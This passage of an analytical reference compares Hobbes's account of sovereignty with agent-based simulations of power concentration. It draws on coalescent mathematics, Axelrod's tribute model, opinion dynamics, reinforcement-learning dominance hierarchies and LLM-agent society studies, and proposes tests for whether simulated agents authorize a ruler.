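Ben might still submit to Carl separately. Hobbes would infer a tacit promise to obey if Ben went on living openly under Carl's protection, even though Ben, like Hume's man carried aboard a ship asleep, has nowhere else to go. Locke held that a conqueror gains no dominion over people who did not oppose him, so Ben would be free of Carl if he had taken no part in the fight.

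In Hobbes's account, subjects also don't always pass to someone else when their ruler falls. Ann's subjects would not pass to Carl if he merely held her prisoner, or if she abdicated for herself and her heirs. In the program, a superior can lose its position only by conceding, and conceding never breaks up the group.

### Four relations between three agents

"Yielding" can mean several things, and a simulation that shows one may not show the others. Each case below involves only Ann, Ben and Carl.

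| Relation | Case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding once | Ann threatens Ben, and he hands over some grain. He fights her the next time. Carl isn't involved. | Ben has no duty to obey Ann tomorrow. |
| Standing submission | Ben promises to obey Ann from now on. Carl has promised nothing and still robs them both. | Ann has no power over Carl. |
| Dominance over all | Ben and Carl each give Ann whatever she demands, because each expects to lose a fight. | Neither owns what Ann does, and each would stop paying if she grew weak. |
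| Authorized sovereignty | Ben and Carl have each given up governing themselves and taken Ann's acts as their own. She awards Ben's field to Carl, and Ben treats the decision as binding on him. | Nothing, as long as Ann can protect them. |

An agent doesn't have to go through these relations in order. Ann can dominate the other two without any standing submission if each of them decides each day that fighting is hopeless. She can also have a promise from both but be too weak to enforce it, in which case they are subjects in name only and, on Hobbes's account, would soon be released from their obligation. Even the last case is a very small commonwealth. Hobbes calls a family that belongs to no larger state "a little monarchy", but says it is properly a commonwealth only if nobody could subdue it without risking a war.

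The baseline runs end with every other agent in standing submission to one superior, who is therefore also a dominant agent. This is more than a series of single surrenders, and Dai and colleagues are justified in calling it a concentration of power through explicit acts of submission. Calling it authorization, as they also do, is not justified, because although the runs contain a doubtful sign of consent, no agent owns another's actions.

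### Evidence that would show authorization

The first thing to add is an action that one agent can perform in another's name. Suppose Ann promises Carl that Ben will deliver 3 units of food in five days, and Ben can refuse when the day comes. The program should record whether Ben delivers and whom Carl blames if Ben doesn't. The agents are treating Ann's promise as Ben's if Carl demands the food from Ben because Ann had authority to promise it, but not if Carl simply robs whichever of them is weaker.

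Payment alone wouldn't show that Ben had authorized Ann, since he might pay because he is afraid of her. Testing whether he still pays when she can't see him wouldn't settle the question either. Hobbes thinks that words without fear are too weak to hold most people to their covenants, so if Ben stopped paying when nobody was watching, he might have authorized Ann and then broken his word.

Varying the scope of the authority would be more informative. Ben could authorize Ann to trade his food but not his land, and Ann could then promise Carl some of each. If Ben merely fears Ann, he should give up both, or whichever he thinks she will punish him for keeping. If he sees himself as the author of her actions, he should accept that he owes Carl the food but dispute that he owes the land. Carl, if he recognizes the limit, should ask for proof of Ann's authority before accepting the land. Hobbes's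 sovereign has no such limit, so this test would establish only that the agents can authorize at all. A further run would have to give Ann unlimited authority and test whether the same agents accept everything she does as their own.

The record should also include the terms each agent read before conceding, every attack on a subordinate, how the superior responded, and whether the subordinate kept obeying afterward when it could have refused. After a superior's defeat, the program should prompt each follower to say whether it accepts the new superior. A researcher could also ask language models to explain their choices, but an agent whose prompt contains the word "authorize" will probably repeat it. The explanations would be more informative if the prompt described the choices without naming the theory.

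## Why permanent and inherited concessions end in one ruler

In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, the concession rules make a single ruler almost inevitable, even for agents that decide by tossing a coin. The argument for this and the calculations below without a named source are original to this reference.

### Counting the independent agents

In a diagram of the concessions, each agent is a dot and each concession is an arrow from the subordinate to its new superior. An independent agent, one that has submitted to nobody, is a dot with no arrow leaving it. At the start, all n agents are independent.

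1. Submission is exclusive, so an agent that already has a superior can't concede to anybody else. Only independent agents concede.
2. Subordinates may act only within their own group, so only an independent agent can win a concession from an outsider.
3. Each concession therefore adds one arrow between two independent agents, and their number falls by one.
4. Submission is permanent, so no arrow disappears and the number never goes back up.
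5. After n − 1 concessions, one independent agent remains.
6. Each new arrow joins two separate groups, so the arrows never form a circle. Anyone who follows them upwards from any agent must arrive at the one that remains. Because submission is inherited, every agent along the way yields to it.

Nine agents need eight concessions to end up with one ruler. The concessions can't form a circle in which Ann commands Ben, Ben commands Carl and Carl commands Ann, because Carl would already be Ann's subordinate through Ben and couldn't rob her. Even if the program let subordinates rob their superiors, a superior who gave in would only swap places with the robber, so the population would have a new ruler but still only one.

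So far the argument shows only that the process can't settle on anything but one ruler while concessions keep happening. To show that it finishes, we must also assume that any two independent agents always have some minimum chance of a concession between them. Suppose that, while at least two independent agents remain, the chance of a concession is at least 1 percent a day. The chance of going 1,000 days without one is then less than 1 in 20,000, and nine agents take at most 800 days on average to come under one ruler.

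One ruler may never emerge, even if the chance of a concession always stays above zero. Suppose Ann and Carl are the last two independent agents, and each gets more confident with every day that neither gives in. If the chance of a concession is 1/4 on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and keeps halving, they have a 58 percent chance of staying apart forever.

### Ancestors and merging sets

Mathematicians call this process Kingman's coalescent and have studied it for decades. Geneticists use it to trace copies of a gene back through earlier generations. Two lines of descent merge when they reach a shared ancestor, and the merging continues until one common ancestor remains. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) lists among the standard conditions a well-mixed population, in which anybody may interact with anybody, and no natural selection. For the simulated agents, this means that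 any two independent agents can meet and neither has an advantage.

*High degrees of random recursive trees* (2015) describes a version of the coalescent in which each merger adds an arrow between the roots of two trees, pointing towards the root of the combined tree. A root represents an independent agent, and the rest of its tree represents its followers. A geneticist cannot tell from the existence of a common ancestor whether that ancestor was exceptional, because some line of descent had to be the last one left.

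Programmers use nearly the same structure in union-find, a method for tracking which items belong together. Every item starts as the representative of its own set. To merge two sets, the program makes one representative point to the other, and to find an item's set, it follows the pointers to the end. *A non-increasing tree growth process for recursive trees and applications* (2017) notes the close relation between union-find and the tree version of the coalescent. The standard method cannot split a set, so a program that keeps merging sets must end with one representative for all the items.

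### Agents that never yield and pairs that never meet

The proviso fails if some agents always resist. One such agent doesn't prevent a single ruler. If the others sometimes yield, they all eventually lose their independence, and the agent that always resists is certain to become the ruler, even if it is the weakest fighter. But two such agents will remain separate rulers, each with a following, and five will produce five rulers. In the runs at a top-p of 0.5, where every agent resisted, all nine would have stayed independent however long the runs lasted.

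The proviso also fails if some agents never meet. Doty and Soloveichik (2015), in *Stable Leader Election in Population Protocols Requires Linear Time*, study very simple agents that meet in random pairs. All start as leaders, and when two leaders meet, one becomes a follower. If the two halves of a population never interact, each half elects its own leader. Doty and Soloveichik use this to show that such a leader can't detect when the election is over, because its interactions would have been the same if there were a rival in the other half.

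*Kingman's coalescent on a random graph* (Addario-Berry, Atamanchuk and Kaye, 2025) covers the case where the missing pairs are scattered at random. Two trees can merge only if their roots form a permitted pair. If a small share q of all pairs is permitted, a large population ends with about 2(1 − q)/q separate trees. With one pair in ten permitted, that is about 18 rulers, whether the population has ten thousand agents or a million.

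These rulers may have very unequal followings. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that, for a given number of trees in a large population, every division of the population among them is equally likely. If two rulers remain, one has more than 90 percent of the population in a fifth of cases. An observer might easily mistake this for a single ruler with a few stragglers, although the two followings can never merge.

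### How long it takes

The expected time depends on how agents find one another. The rates below are illustrative, chosen only to make nine agents take about 21 days, as they did in the run that Dai and colleagues plotted.

Suppose first that each independent agent looks for a rival and brings about a merger at rate a per day. When k independent agents remain, they produce ka mergers a day between them, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(ka). Adding up the waits from n agents down to 2 gives

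T = (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / a

With a = 0.087, each independent agent causes a merger every 11 or 12 days. Nine agents then take about 21 days to come under one ruler, five take about 15, and fifteen take about 27.

Alternatively, suppose each pair of independent agents merges at rate p. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k agents, so the average wait is 2/(pk(k − 1)), and the sum simplifies to

T = (2/p)(1 − 1/n)

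The time to reach one ruler hardly depends on n. A larger population has far more pairs, so the early mergers happen very quickly and the last few take most of the time. With p = 0.085, nine agents take 21 days. The first merger takes about eight hours on average, and the last takes nearly 12 days, over half the total.

A third possibility is that agents meet at random, as in the work of Doty and Soloveichik. Late in the process, most meetings involve a subordinate and change nothing. When k of the n agents are still independent, the chance that a random pair consists of two independent agents is k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The expected number of meetings until one ruler remains is therefore exactly (n − 1)², which is 64 for nine agents and 998,001 for a thousand.

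| Number of agents | Days if each independent agent finds a rival | Days if each pair merges at a fixed rate | Days if agents meet at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| 9 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 15 | 27 | 22 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 24 | 2,947 |

The rates were chosen so that all three columns give 21 days for nine agents, but for a thousand agents the columns differ greatly. A fixed rate per pair is implausible in a large population because the simulation lets each agent start only one action a day, so an agent can't threaten hundreds of rivals at once. The time would then be closer to 75 days if independent agents seek one another out, and closer to 2,947 if they waste most of their robberies on other agents' subordinates.

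Doty and Soloveichik prove that agents with a fixed number of internal states need at least on the order of n² meetings to elect one leader, under any protocol. According to *Near-Optimal Leader Election in Population Protocols on Graphs* (2022), letting the number of states grow very slowly with the population reduces this to the order of n log n. If only neighbours in a network can meet, the expected number of meetings ranges from a constant to the order of n³, depending on the network.

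Individual runs would also vary a lot. In *Universal tree structures in directed polymers and models of evolving populations* (2008), the time for a coalescent to finish is a sum of independent, exponentially distributed waits, which are often far longer than average. If each pair merges at p = 0.085, the last two rulers remain separate for more than 35 days in one run out of twenty. So a researcher who stops a run on day 40 and finds two camps can't tell whether they are stable or just haven't merged yet.

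For the same reason, telling the columns of the table apart would take many runs. With nine agents, the standard deviation of the total time is about 8 days if each agent finds a rival and about 13 if each pair merges at a fixed rate. Each changed setting usually gets three runs, and an average over three would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 days, about as large as the differences in total time between 5, 9 and 15 agents.

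### Who ends up on top

The counting argument doesn't show which agent will become the ruler, and strength predicts this poorly when an agent with a strength advantage of 0.4 wins only 60 percent of its fights.

Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, analyse contests in which player i has a value v_i and beats player j with probability v_i/(v_i + v_j), which is the simulation's rule if v_i is e raised to the power of agent i's strength. They prove that the best player's chance of winning the tournament is at least that player's share of the total value, and they give an upper bound. For nine agents with typical strengths, and one fight for each concession, the bounds put the strongest agent's chance of ruling between 15 and 17 percent, compared with 11 percent if the ruler were chosen by lot. The weakest agent's chance is at most 8 percent.

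The simulation favours strong agents somewhat more, because one lost fight seldom leads to a concession. If two agents fight until one has lost four times and gives in, an agent that wins 60 percent of single fights wins 71 percent of these contests. The strongest of the nine agents then ends up ruling in roughly a fifth to a quarter of runs, so another agent still rules in most of them.

The order of the fights also matters. Adler and colleagues show that when one player is better than the rest and the rest are equal, the worst format for the best player is one match at a time, which is also how concessions happen. Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez explain in *Scaling in Tournaments* that weak players do better in this format than in full rounds because they can survive by sitting idle while others eliminate each other. If the weaker player wins 40 percent of matches, the paper's formulas imply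 that the winner among 1,000 players typically comes from around the top 25 percent in strength with one match at a time, and from around the top 16 percent when everyone plays in every round.

Inherited submission makes idleness even more rewarding. Suppose Carl farms quietly while Ann acquires seven followers. Only personal strength counts in a fight, so Ann is no harder to beat than when she was alone. If she concedes to Carl, he gains eight subordinates at once. When all pairs of independent agents are equally likely to meet and either agent is equally likely to concede, one in eight runs with nine agents ends this way, with a ruler to whom only one agent ever personally conceded.

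On the same assumptions, an average of 2.7 of the ruler's eight subordinates conceded to it directly. The ruler inherited the other 5.3 when it defeated their superiors. In a population of 1,000, the ruler would have received between seven and eight concessions and inherited more than 990 subordinates. Even if a concession counted as the consent that authorization requires, most subjects would have consented to someone other than the ruler.

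### Without exclusivity

Suppose concessions are still permanent and inherited, but subordinates can submit to more than one superior. Ben and Dora each concede to Ann and later to Carl. Under the original rules, three concessions would have been enough to produce one ruler. Here the agents have made four, but Ann and Carl both remain independent, so neither has to give way to the other, and each may take whatever Ben and Dora have.

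The number of independent agents stopped falling because Ben's and Dora's second concessions came from agents that were no longer independent. The number still can't rise. If Ann and Carl keep some minimum chance of a concession, one eventually yields to the other, who then rules all three other agents. Exclusivity therefore reduces the number of concessions needed, but a single ruler can emerge without it.

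Dropping the exclusive rule could still make the proviso less likely to hold. Under that rule, Carl can gain a new subordinate only by beating another independent agent. If he can share Ann's subordinates, who have already shown that they give in, he has less reason to risk a fight with her. Ann and Carl might then live off the same subordinates indefinitely.

### Without inheritance

Suppose instead that submission is permanent and exclusive but not inherited. Ben concedes to Ann, Dora concedes to Carl, and then Ann concedes to Carl. The outcome depends on what happens to Ben.

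If Ben remains Ann's subordinate, the chain of command runs from Carl to Ann to Ben, with Dora directly under Carl. Carl is the only independent agent left, as before, but he is not dominant because Ben has no duty to yield to him. Exclusivity even prevents Ben from submitting to Carl later. This resembles the feudal principle that my vassal's vassal is not my vassal. With nine agents, if either agent in a pair is equally likely to concede, the agent at the top would have authority over only 2.7 of the others on average.

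If Ann's concession releases Ben, the number of independent agents stays at two, because Ann loses her independence and Ben regains his. Ben's release adds one independent agent, just as his withdrawal would if the rules allowed exit. A concession by a leader with many followers sets the process back much further. If Ann had five followers and her concession released them all, the number of independent agents would increase by four.

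A single ruler can still emerge, but it takes far longer. We can see how much longer by giving each group with s members, including its leader, a score of 2^(s−1) − 1. A lone agent scores 0, a pair scores 1, a group of three scores 3 and a group of four scores 7. If each side is equally likely to concede, every concession raises the total score by an average of exactly 1. For example, when the leader of a group of three meets a lone agent, the total is 3. If the lone agent joins the group, the total becomes 7. If the leader instead joins the lone agent and releases the two followers, the result is a pair and two lone agents, with a total of 1. The average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is 1 more than the starting total.

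The total starts at 0 and reaches 2^(n−1) − 1 when one agent rules everybody. The expected number of concessions is therefore also 2^(n−1) − 1, no matter which independent agents meet. Four agents need 7 concessions on average instead of 3, and nine agents need 255 instead of 8. At a pace of eight concessions in 21 days, nine agents would take nearly two years, and each additional agent would roughly double the number of concessions.

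So inheritance contributes much more to the result than exclusivity does. With inheritance, a leader's defeat adds to the winner's power without undoing the earlier concessions.

### What the outcome is evidence for

Suppose that each day every independent agent robs another at random, and the victim tosses a coin, instead of using a language model, to decide whether to concede. These agents have no fear of death, no memory and no desire for peace, but they are certain to end up under one ruler. Since coin-tossing agents would also produce one ruler in all four runs, the final outcome of the baseline runs isn't evidence that language models reason as Hobbes thought people do, or that they prefer a single ruler to several.

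The outcome does provide evidence about whether agents rob and concede often enough for the process to finish, which the rules of concession don't guarantee. The runs at a top-p of 0.5, where nobody conceded, are as informative about this as the successful ones. The counting argument also doesn't determine how agents behave once they have a ruler, since it applies whether subordinates farm, trade or keep robbing one another.

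The timing of the concessions could also help show how the agents behave. In runs with nine agents, the last merger should take about 27 percent of the total time if each independent agent finds a rival at a constant rate, and about 56 percent if each pair merges at a constant rate. If the last merger took only 5 percent on average over many runs, agents would probably be yielding more readily to leaders with large followings. The rules don't require this, so the tendency would come from the agents themselves.

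Which agent becomes ruler is also worth recording. If the ruler were chosen at random from nine agents, the strongest would rule in about nine of 85 runs. If it ruled in 40, agents would be choosing their fights well or recognizing a stronger agent when they met one.

The best test would be to let a leader's concession release its followers, and then count the concessions needed to reach one ruler. Nine agents that toss coins need 255 on average. If nine language-model agents with equal strengths regularly needed only 20, the rules couldn't explain the difference. It would have to come from the agents' behavior, such as returning to a former superior or rallying behind whoever is ahead.

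## Pairwise models that produce several powers or changing leaders

When concessions are permanent and inherited, each one reduces the number of independent agents. In other models, an agent that yields gives up a single payment, part of its support or a little esteem, and later encounters can reverse the change. These models usually produce several powers, or a leader whom another agent eventually replaces. But one of them tends towards a single dominant agent once every agent can reach every other.

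### The tribute model

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to explain how new states form out of smaller units. His 1995 paper, *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, puts ten actors on a circle, so that each has two neighbours. Each starts with a random wealth between 300 and 500. Every year the program activates three actors at random, one after another, and each may demand tribute from a neighbour. The neighbour can either pay 250 (or everything it has, if that is less) or fight. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to 25 percent of the other side's wealth, so the poorer side loses more. Every actor harvests 20 at the end of the year.

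The actors follow simple rules instead of calculating the best possible move. An active actor calculates each possible target's vulnerability by subtracting the target's wealth from its own and dividing the result by its own wealth. It multiplies this by the amount the target could pay and chooses the target with the highest result. If no possible target is weaker than the actor, it makes no demand. The target fights only if fighting would cost it less than paying.

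Suppose Ann has 500 and demands tribute from Ben, who has 400. Fighting would cost Ben 125 (25 percent of Ann's wealth) and paying would cost him 250, so he fights. Ann loses 100 (25 percent of Ben's wealth). She ends with 400 and Ben with 275, and both would have been better off if she had demanded nothing. Without allies, Ann needs at least 1,000, or at least four times Ben's wealth, to make him prefer to pay. Nobody is that rich at the start, so the first demands always lead to fights.

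Payments and fights also change how committed the actors are to one another. Commitment between two actors starts at zero. It rises by 10 percentage points when one pays tribute to the other or when they fight on the same side, and it falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. It stays between 0 and 100 percent and is always mutual, so a patron becomes as committed to its client as the client is to it. When two actors fight, an adjacent actor joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. If it is equally committed to both, it stays out.

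Commitment also lets an actor demand tribute from actors that are not its neighbors. For example, actor 5 can demand tribute from actor 8 only if actors 6 and 7 join the demand, and they join only if they are more committed to actor 5 than to actor 8.

### Five histories of a thousand years

Axelrod ran the model five times with the same settings, for 1,000 years each, and got very different histories. The first run had three wealthy actors and a sudden collapse after year 900. The second had four wealthy actors and no fights after year 200. The third had two wealthy actors, uneven fighting and several moderate declines in total wealth. Starting rich didn't help, as half of the 14 actors that ended with wealth above 10,000 had begun with less than the average. Even in runs of 10,000 years, large wars recurred and strong actors continued to rise and fall.

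Axelrod calls a group of actors a cluster if they are all committed to one another at 50 percent or more. By year 50 of the second run, the ten actors had divided into two clusters with no commitments between them. Fighting causes this division because each fight strengthens commitments within a side and weakens any between sides. When Axelrod made the actors ignore wealth and always fight, two clusters formed again, and one had virtually all the wealth.

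The strongest member of a cluster collects tribute from the others, and no member ever fought it. Axelrod notes that the rules would allow several members to combine against it. The rules make this unlikely, however, because an actor makes a demand only if its own side would be stronger, and the possible rebels' allies are usually committed to the strongest member too. Once that member has 1,000 in wealth, a target also loses no more by paying its demand than by fighting it alone.

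The smaller members did fight one another, sometimes while the strongest stood aside because it was equally committed to both. Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, ran the model with 100 agents on a grid and found that in the second half of 50 runs of 1,000 years, about 86 percent of conflicts were between agents at least 50 percent committed to each other. The set of powerful agents also changed during periods of frequent conflict. Hobbes wanted a sovereign who would settle quarrels between subjects, but in this model a patron fully committed to both sides cannot do so.

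### How clients bring down a patron

Unlike the superiors in the simulation by Dai and colleagues, Axelrod's patrons can protect their clients, and they pay for it.

Suppose Ben has 500 and faces a demand from a coalition that can bring 8,000 to a fight. On his own he would lose everything by fighting, so he would pay 250. Now suppose Ann has 10,000 and is 50 percent committed to Ben, so she contributes 5,000. The coalition destroys 2,000, which is 25 percent of its 8,000, and the defenders share this loss in proportion to their contributions. Ben loses 182 and Ann loses 1,818. Ben fights because he loses 68 less than he would by paying, and Ann bears most of the loss from his decision.

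Something like this ruined actor 5, the richest in Axelrod's first run. In year 911, actor 10 made a demand on actor 9, and the resulting war involved all ten actors. Actor 5 was only 10 percent committed to actor 9, so it contributed 10 percent of its wealth and suffered only slightly. But fighting on the same side raised its commitment, and in a second war that year it contributed 20 percent. Five more wars with the same alignment followed between 915 and 918. Each side contributed more of its wealth as the wars went on, and the fighting destroyed over three quarters of all wealth. Axelrod compares this to "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for great powers taking on too many commitments. Only one of the five runs had a collapse on this scale.

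The wars depend on a weakness in the actors' decision rule. Axelrod also tried a better rule, under which an actor makes no demand on a target that would lose less by fighting than by paying. An actor that used it did much better than the others. If every actor used it, there would be no wars, because wealth and commitments are public and an actor could always predict a refusal. Commitments would then never fall, since only fighting on opposite sides reduces them. Axelrod doesn't report how many powers would emerge in that case, so the changing fortunes of the strong may be largely due to actors that make demands without checking whether the target will pay.

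### When everyone can reach everyone

In one variation, Axelrod let every actor make demands on every other, as countries with navies can. He found that "a single powerful actor tends to dominate" and that commitments were relatively dense. This is the closest the model comes to Hobbes's single power, and it is informative because the rules for demands, fights and commitments stayed the same. However, Axelrod reports the result in one sentence and doesn't say how many runs ended this way or how long the dominant actor lasted.

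Distance protects actors on the circle, because an outsider cannot reach an actor in the middle of a cluster unless the members in between change sides. Distance also limits how much tribute a strong actor can collect. With three activations a year among ten actors, each is active 0.3 times a year on average and can collect at most 75 a year in payments of 250. Two neighbours together harvest only 40 a year, so an actor that could tax only its neighbours would soon exhaust them. The nine other actors together harvest 180 a year, which is more than enough to cover the 75.

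### Esteem in place of force

Deffuant, Carletti and Huet (2018), in *The Leviathan model*, built a model from Hobbes's remark that people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves. Its agents don't fight or own anything. Each has an opinion between −1 and +1 of every agent it knows, including itself, and random pairs meet and talk. Two rules change their opinions:

- Opinion propagation: each agent moves its opinions towards those of the agent it is talking to. They discuss themselves, each other and a few acquaintances. An agent has more influence on a listener who values it more than the listener values itself.
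- Vanity: an agent thinks better of those who seem to value it more than it values itself, and worse of those who seem to value it less.

For agents *i* and *j*, the vanity rule is

new opinion of *j* = old opinion of *j* + ω × (*j*'s opinion of *i* − *i*'s opinion of itself + noise)

The number ω sets the strength of vanity. The noise, a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 in the main experiments, represents misunderstanding. Suppose Ben's opinion of himself is 0.3, Ann's opinion of him is −0.2, and ω is 0.4. Without noise, Ben lowers his opinion of Ann by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Ann may then feel undervalued when they next meet and lower her opinion of Ben, so one slight can start a long feud.

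Deffuant and colleagues varied the strength of the two rules and found five main patterns. The table lists them roughly in order from strong propagation and weak vanity to weak propagation and strong vanity, although the conditions for neighbouring patterns overlap.

| Pattern | What the agents think of one another |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | They agree about each agent's standing. Many agents have a low standing and few have a high one. |
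| Dominance | They all think highly of one agent and poorly of most others. |
| Crisis | Each thinks poorly of everybody, including itself. |
| Elite | Elite agents think well of themselves and one friend. The others think poorly of themselves and one another. |
| Equality | Each thinks well of itself and a few friends, and poorly of everybody else. |

Under dominance, the leader is secure for a long time but not permanently. In the 40-agent run that Deffuant and colleagues show, the leader changed three times in 50,000 steps of 20 meetings each, or a million meetings in total. A change happens when a second agent's reputation rises as high as the leader's. The two then compete, and only one remains on top. With other settings, a struggle between two equally strong leaders destroys both reputations, and the population returns to the crisis pattern until a new leader emerges.

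Noise helps to start these struggles. A leader whose opinion of itself is close to +1 is much more likely to receive less esteem than it thinks it deserves than to receive more. When an ally's opinion of the leader slips, the leader lowers its own opinion of the ally. Most of the population copies this lower opinion, which usually ends the challenge. If the ally's reputation is already as high as the leader's, the quarrel damages both their reputations.

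Deffuant and colleagues think that the model confirms Hobbes's main intuitions, because the same rules can produce both general distrust and the dominance of one agent. They also point out that Hobbes didn't consider the equality and elite patterns. More importantly, the dominant agent can't punish, protect or command anybody, so nobody submits to it out of fear, whereas Hobbes's subjects do fear their sovereign. The model therefore supports the narrower claim that vanity and gossip can raise one agent above the rest for a while. It also suggests how separate pairs could name the same ruler without meeting in one place, since strong gossip gives everybody much the same opinion of each candidate.

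### Pecking orders among learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents change their behaviour by trial and error to increase a score. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six such agents on the game of Chicken. In each round the program divides the agents into random pairs. Each agent sees only who its opponent is, then plays hawk or dove. A hawk that meets a dove scores 5 and the dove scores −2. Two doves score 0 each and two hawks score −10 each. An agent therefore scores more by playing hawk against an opponent that will yield, and by yielding to one that won't.

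In most populations, each pair settled into a fixed relation in which one agent usually played hawk and the other dove. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which 17 contained a circle of dominance and the other 231 ranked the agents in a single order from top to bottom.

Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which 720 are straight lines. If a separate coin toss had settled each pair, only about 2 percent of populations would have formed a line. The pairs must therefore have influenced one another, probably because an agent that gets its way with one opponent becomes more aggressive towards others. But who ends up at the top looks arbitrary. If about 283 populations had each formed one of the 720 lines at random, we would expect about 234 different lines, very close to the 231 observed.

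A hierarchy can persist after most of its members are replaced. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80 percent of the old relations among themselves. The trained agents taught them by continuing to play hawk against former subordinates, which punished resistance with a score of −10. Clear dominance relations became less common when the researchers made opponents harder to recognise.

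The agent at the top of a line dominates the other five, but it isn't a sovereign. It takes part in only five of the 15 relations, and the other ten don't depend on it. Suppose Ann dominates Ben and Carl, and Ben dominates Carl. When Ben takes something from Carl, Ann gets no share, and she can't order Ben to do it or stop him. If Ann disappeared, Ben would still dominate Carl, whereas the subjects of a fallen Hobbesian sovereign would return to the state of nature. One member of each pair yields, so the agents avoid fights without a common power over them. A fall in fighting is therefore poor evidence that a population has a sovereign.

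Even these rankings shifted in preliminary experiments with faster learning, where agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding a disadvantage to being dominant, since in the current game a higher rank always brings a higher score.

### Leaders among language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 report leaders or authority among LLM agents, but in both of them the design helps to produce the result.

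*MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) presents a system that writes social science papers, partly by running simulations. One case study tests the claim that conflict is necessary for a state to form. It varies a number, *m*, that measures how effectively spending on conflict turns into success. In a common formula for contests, an agent that spends twice as much as its opponent wins half the time when *m* is 0 and two thirds of the time when *m* is 1. In the simulation, leaders began to appear at *m* = 0.86 and became stable above 0.97. The paper also gives thresholds of 0.76 and 1.0, probably the predictions of the economic theory the simulation was meant to test.

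Agents spent about 23 percent of their resources on conflict without government and less than 10 percent with it. Liu and Xiong say this agrees with the theory, but the theory predicts 30 to 45 percent without government.

The more serious problem is that the design assumes much of the conclusion. One restriction forbids agents to impose government except by violence, so any government imposed on others requires conflict. The design also moves the population through three stages, named after stone, bronze and iron soldiers, with *m* rising at each stage, and gives the agents a series of goals related to the research topic. This plan appears in the agents' records. One agent reports that it "supported the Bronze Soldier Stage", an unlikely aim for someone living before the first state. In a further test, Liu and Xiong judged the simulation by how closely its results matched the theory, so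 a population that refuted the theory would have counted as a bad simulation. The results give the proportion of agents who were leaders but don't establish whether one leader ruled the rest.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for authority that nobody had formally granted. They simulated 18 agents, consisting of two clans of six and six agents without family ties, for 30 rounds. In each round, the agents form communities based on how close they feel to one another, make speeches and suggest how they and others should divide their labour. Each agent then decides for itself. The program pools what each community produces and shares it out according to the members' preferences. No agent can rob or punish another.

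An agent has high authority in this study if others' final choices closely match its suggestions. Authority remained unequal throughout, and agents that made more suggestions had more of it, but no single ruler emerged. When the two clans had similar skills, only about 7 percent of suggestions passed between them.

These results are weak evidence about submission. An agent that makes no suggestions has zero authority by definition, which explains part of the link between suggestions and authority. The measure also can't distinguish influence from good guessing. If Ben is good at growing grain and Ann suggests that he grow grain, she gains authority even if he would have done it anyway. This matters because the agents soon specialised in stable kinds of work, which made their choices easy to predict. And since Ji and colleagues created the two clans themselves, it isn't surprising that the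 population had more than one centre.

The inequality in authority depends on how Ji and colleagues built the agents, as well as on the agents' freedom to follow or ignore advice. In the full design, each agent has separate steps for judging others' emotions and ethics and for updating its ties to them. Without these steps, average authority fell by 70 percent with two of the language models and by 39 percent with the third.

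### Reach, partial commitment, cost and noise

Four features help explain why these models often fail to produce one lasting ruler. The evidence is strongest for reach, because Axelrod changed it while keeping the rest of the tribute model the same. But wide reach isn't enough to produce a single ruler, since any two agents can meet in the model by Deffuant and colleagues, and most of its patterns have no single leader.

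Partial commitment makes it harder to merge groups of followers. In the tribute model, if Ben and Ann never fight on the same side, Ben has to pay Ann five times to become 50 percent committed to her. If Ann then pays Carl, Ben's commitment to Carl doesn't change, so Carl gains a little of Ann's support and none of Ben's. Under inherited submission, Carl would have gained the full support of both. Partial commitment also lets Ben support two patrons at once, which leaves him neutral when they fight each other.

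Protection can weaken a patron in the tribute model because the patron doesn't control its clients' decisions. Ben chooses whether to fight, and Ann has to help him in proportion to her commitment. Hobbes avoids this by giving the sovereign alone the right to make war and peace. Adding real protection to the simulation by Dai and colleagues without also giving the superior that right would probably make its ruler less secure.

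Noise can create or remove a ruler, depending on whether agents can lose what they have gained. In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, where concessions were permanent, noise helped create a ruler. In the model by Deffuant and colleagues, the same kind of accident that raises a leader can later raise a rival. Suppose that each of eight agents, while independent, has a 10 percent chance each day of submitting to Ann, and that each submission has a 5 percent chance each day of ending through a misunderstanding. In the long run, each agent is under Ann two thirds of the time, but all eight are under her at once only about 4 percent of the time. If the submissions were permanent, she would eventually rule all eight for good.

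## What changes when a concession can be withdrawn

An agent in the simulation by Dai and colleagues can never take back a concession, and Hobbes gives subjects very few ways to do so. If subordinates could leave, a ruler would have to keep them as well as win them, which would affect how long a single ruler lasts and whether it has any reason to treat them well.

### Why Hobbes forbids withdrawal

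In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that subjects can't get rid of their monarch without his permission, either to live without government or to choose a different one. They have already covenanted to own one ruler's actions, so they can't make a later covenant that conflicts with it. Some people in Hobbes's time justified disobedience by claiming a new covenant with God. Hobbes calls this a lie, because he thinks people can covenant with God only through God's representative, who is the sovereign. In chapter 21, he adds that a subject who travels abroad with permission is still a subject.

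The sovereign probably couldn't grant a general right to leave. Hobbes says in chapter 21 that a sovereign's grant of liberty is void if it makes protecting the subjects impossible, unless the sovereign openly gives up the sovereignty. He doesn't apply this to leaving, but a ruler would struggle to plan a defence if soldiers and taxpayers could leave at any time.

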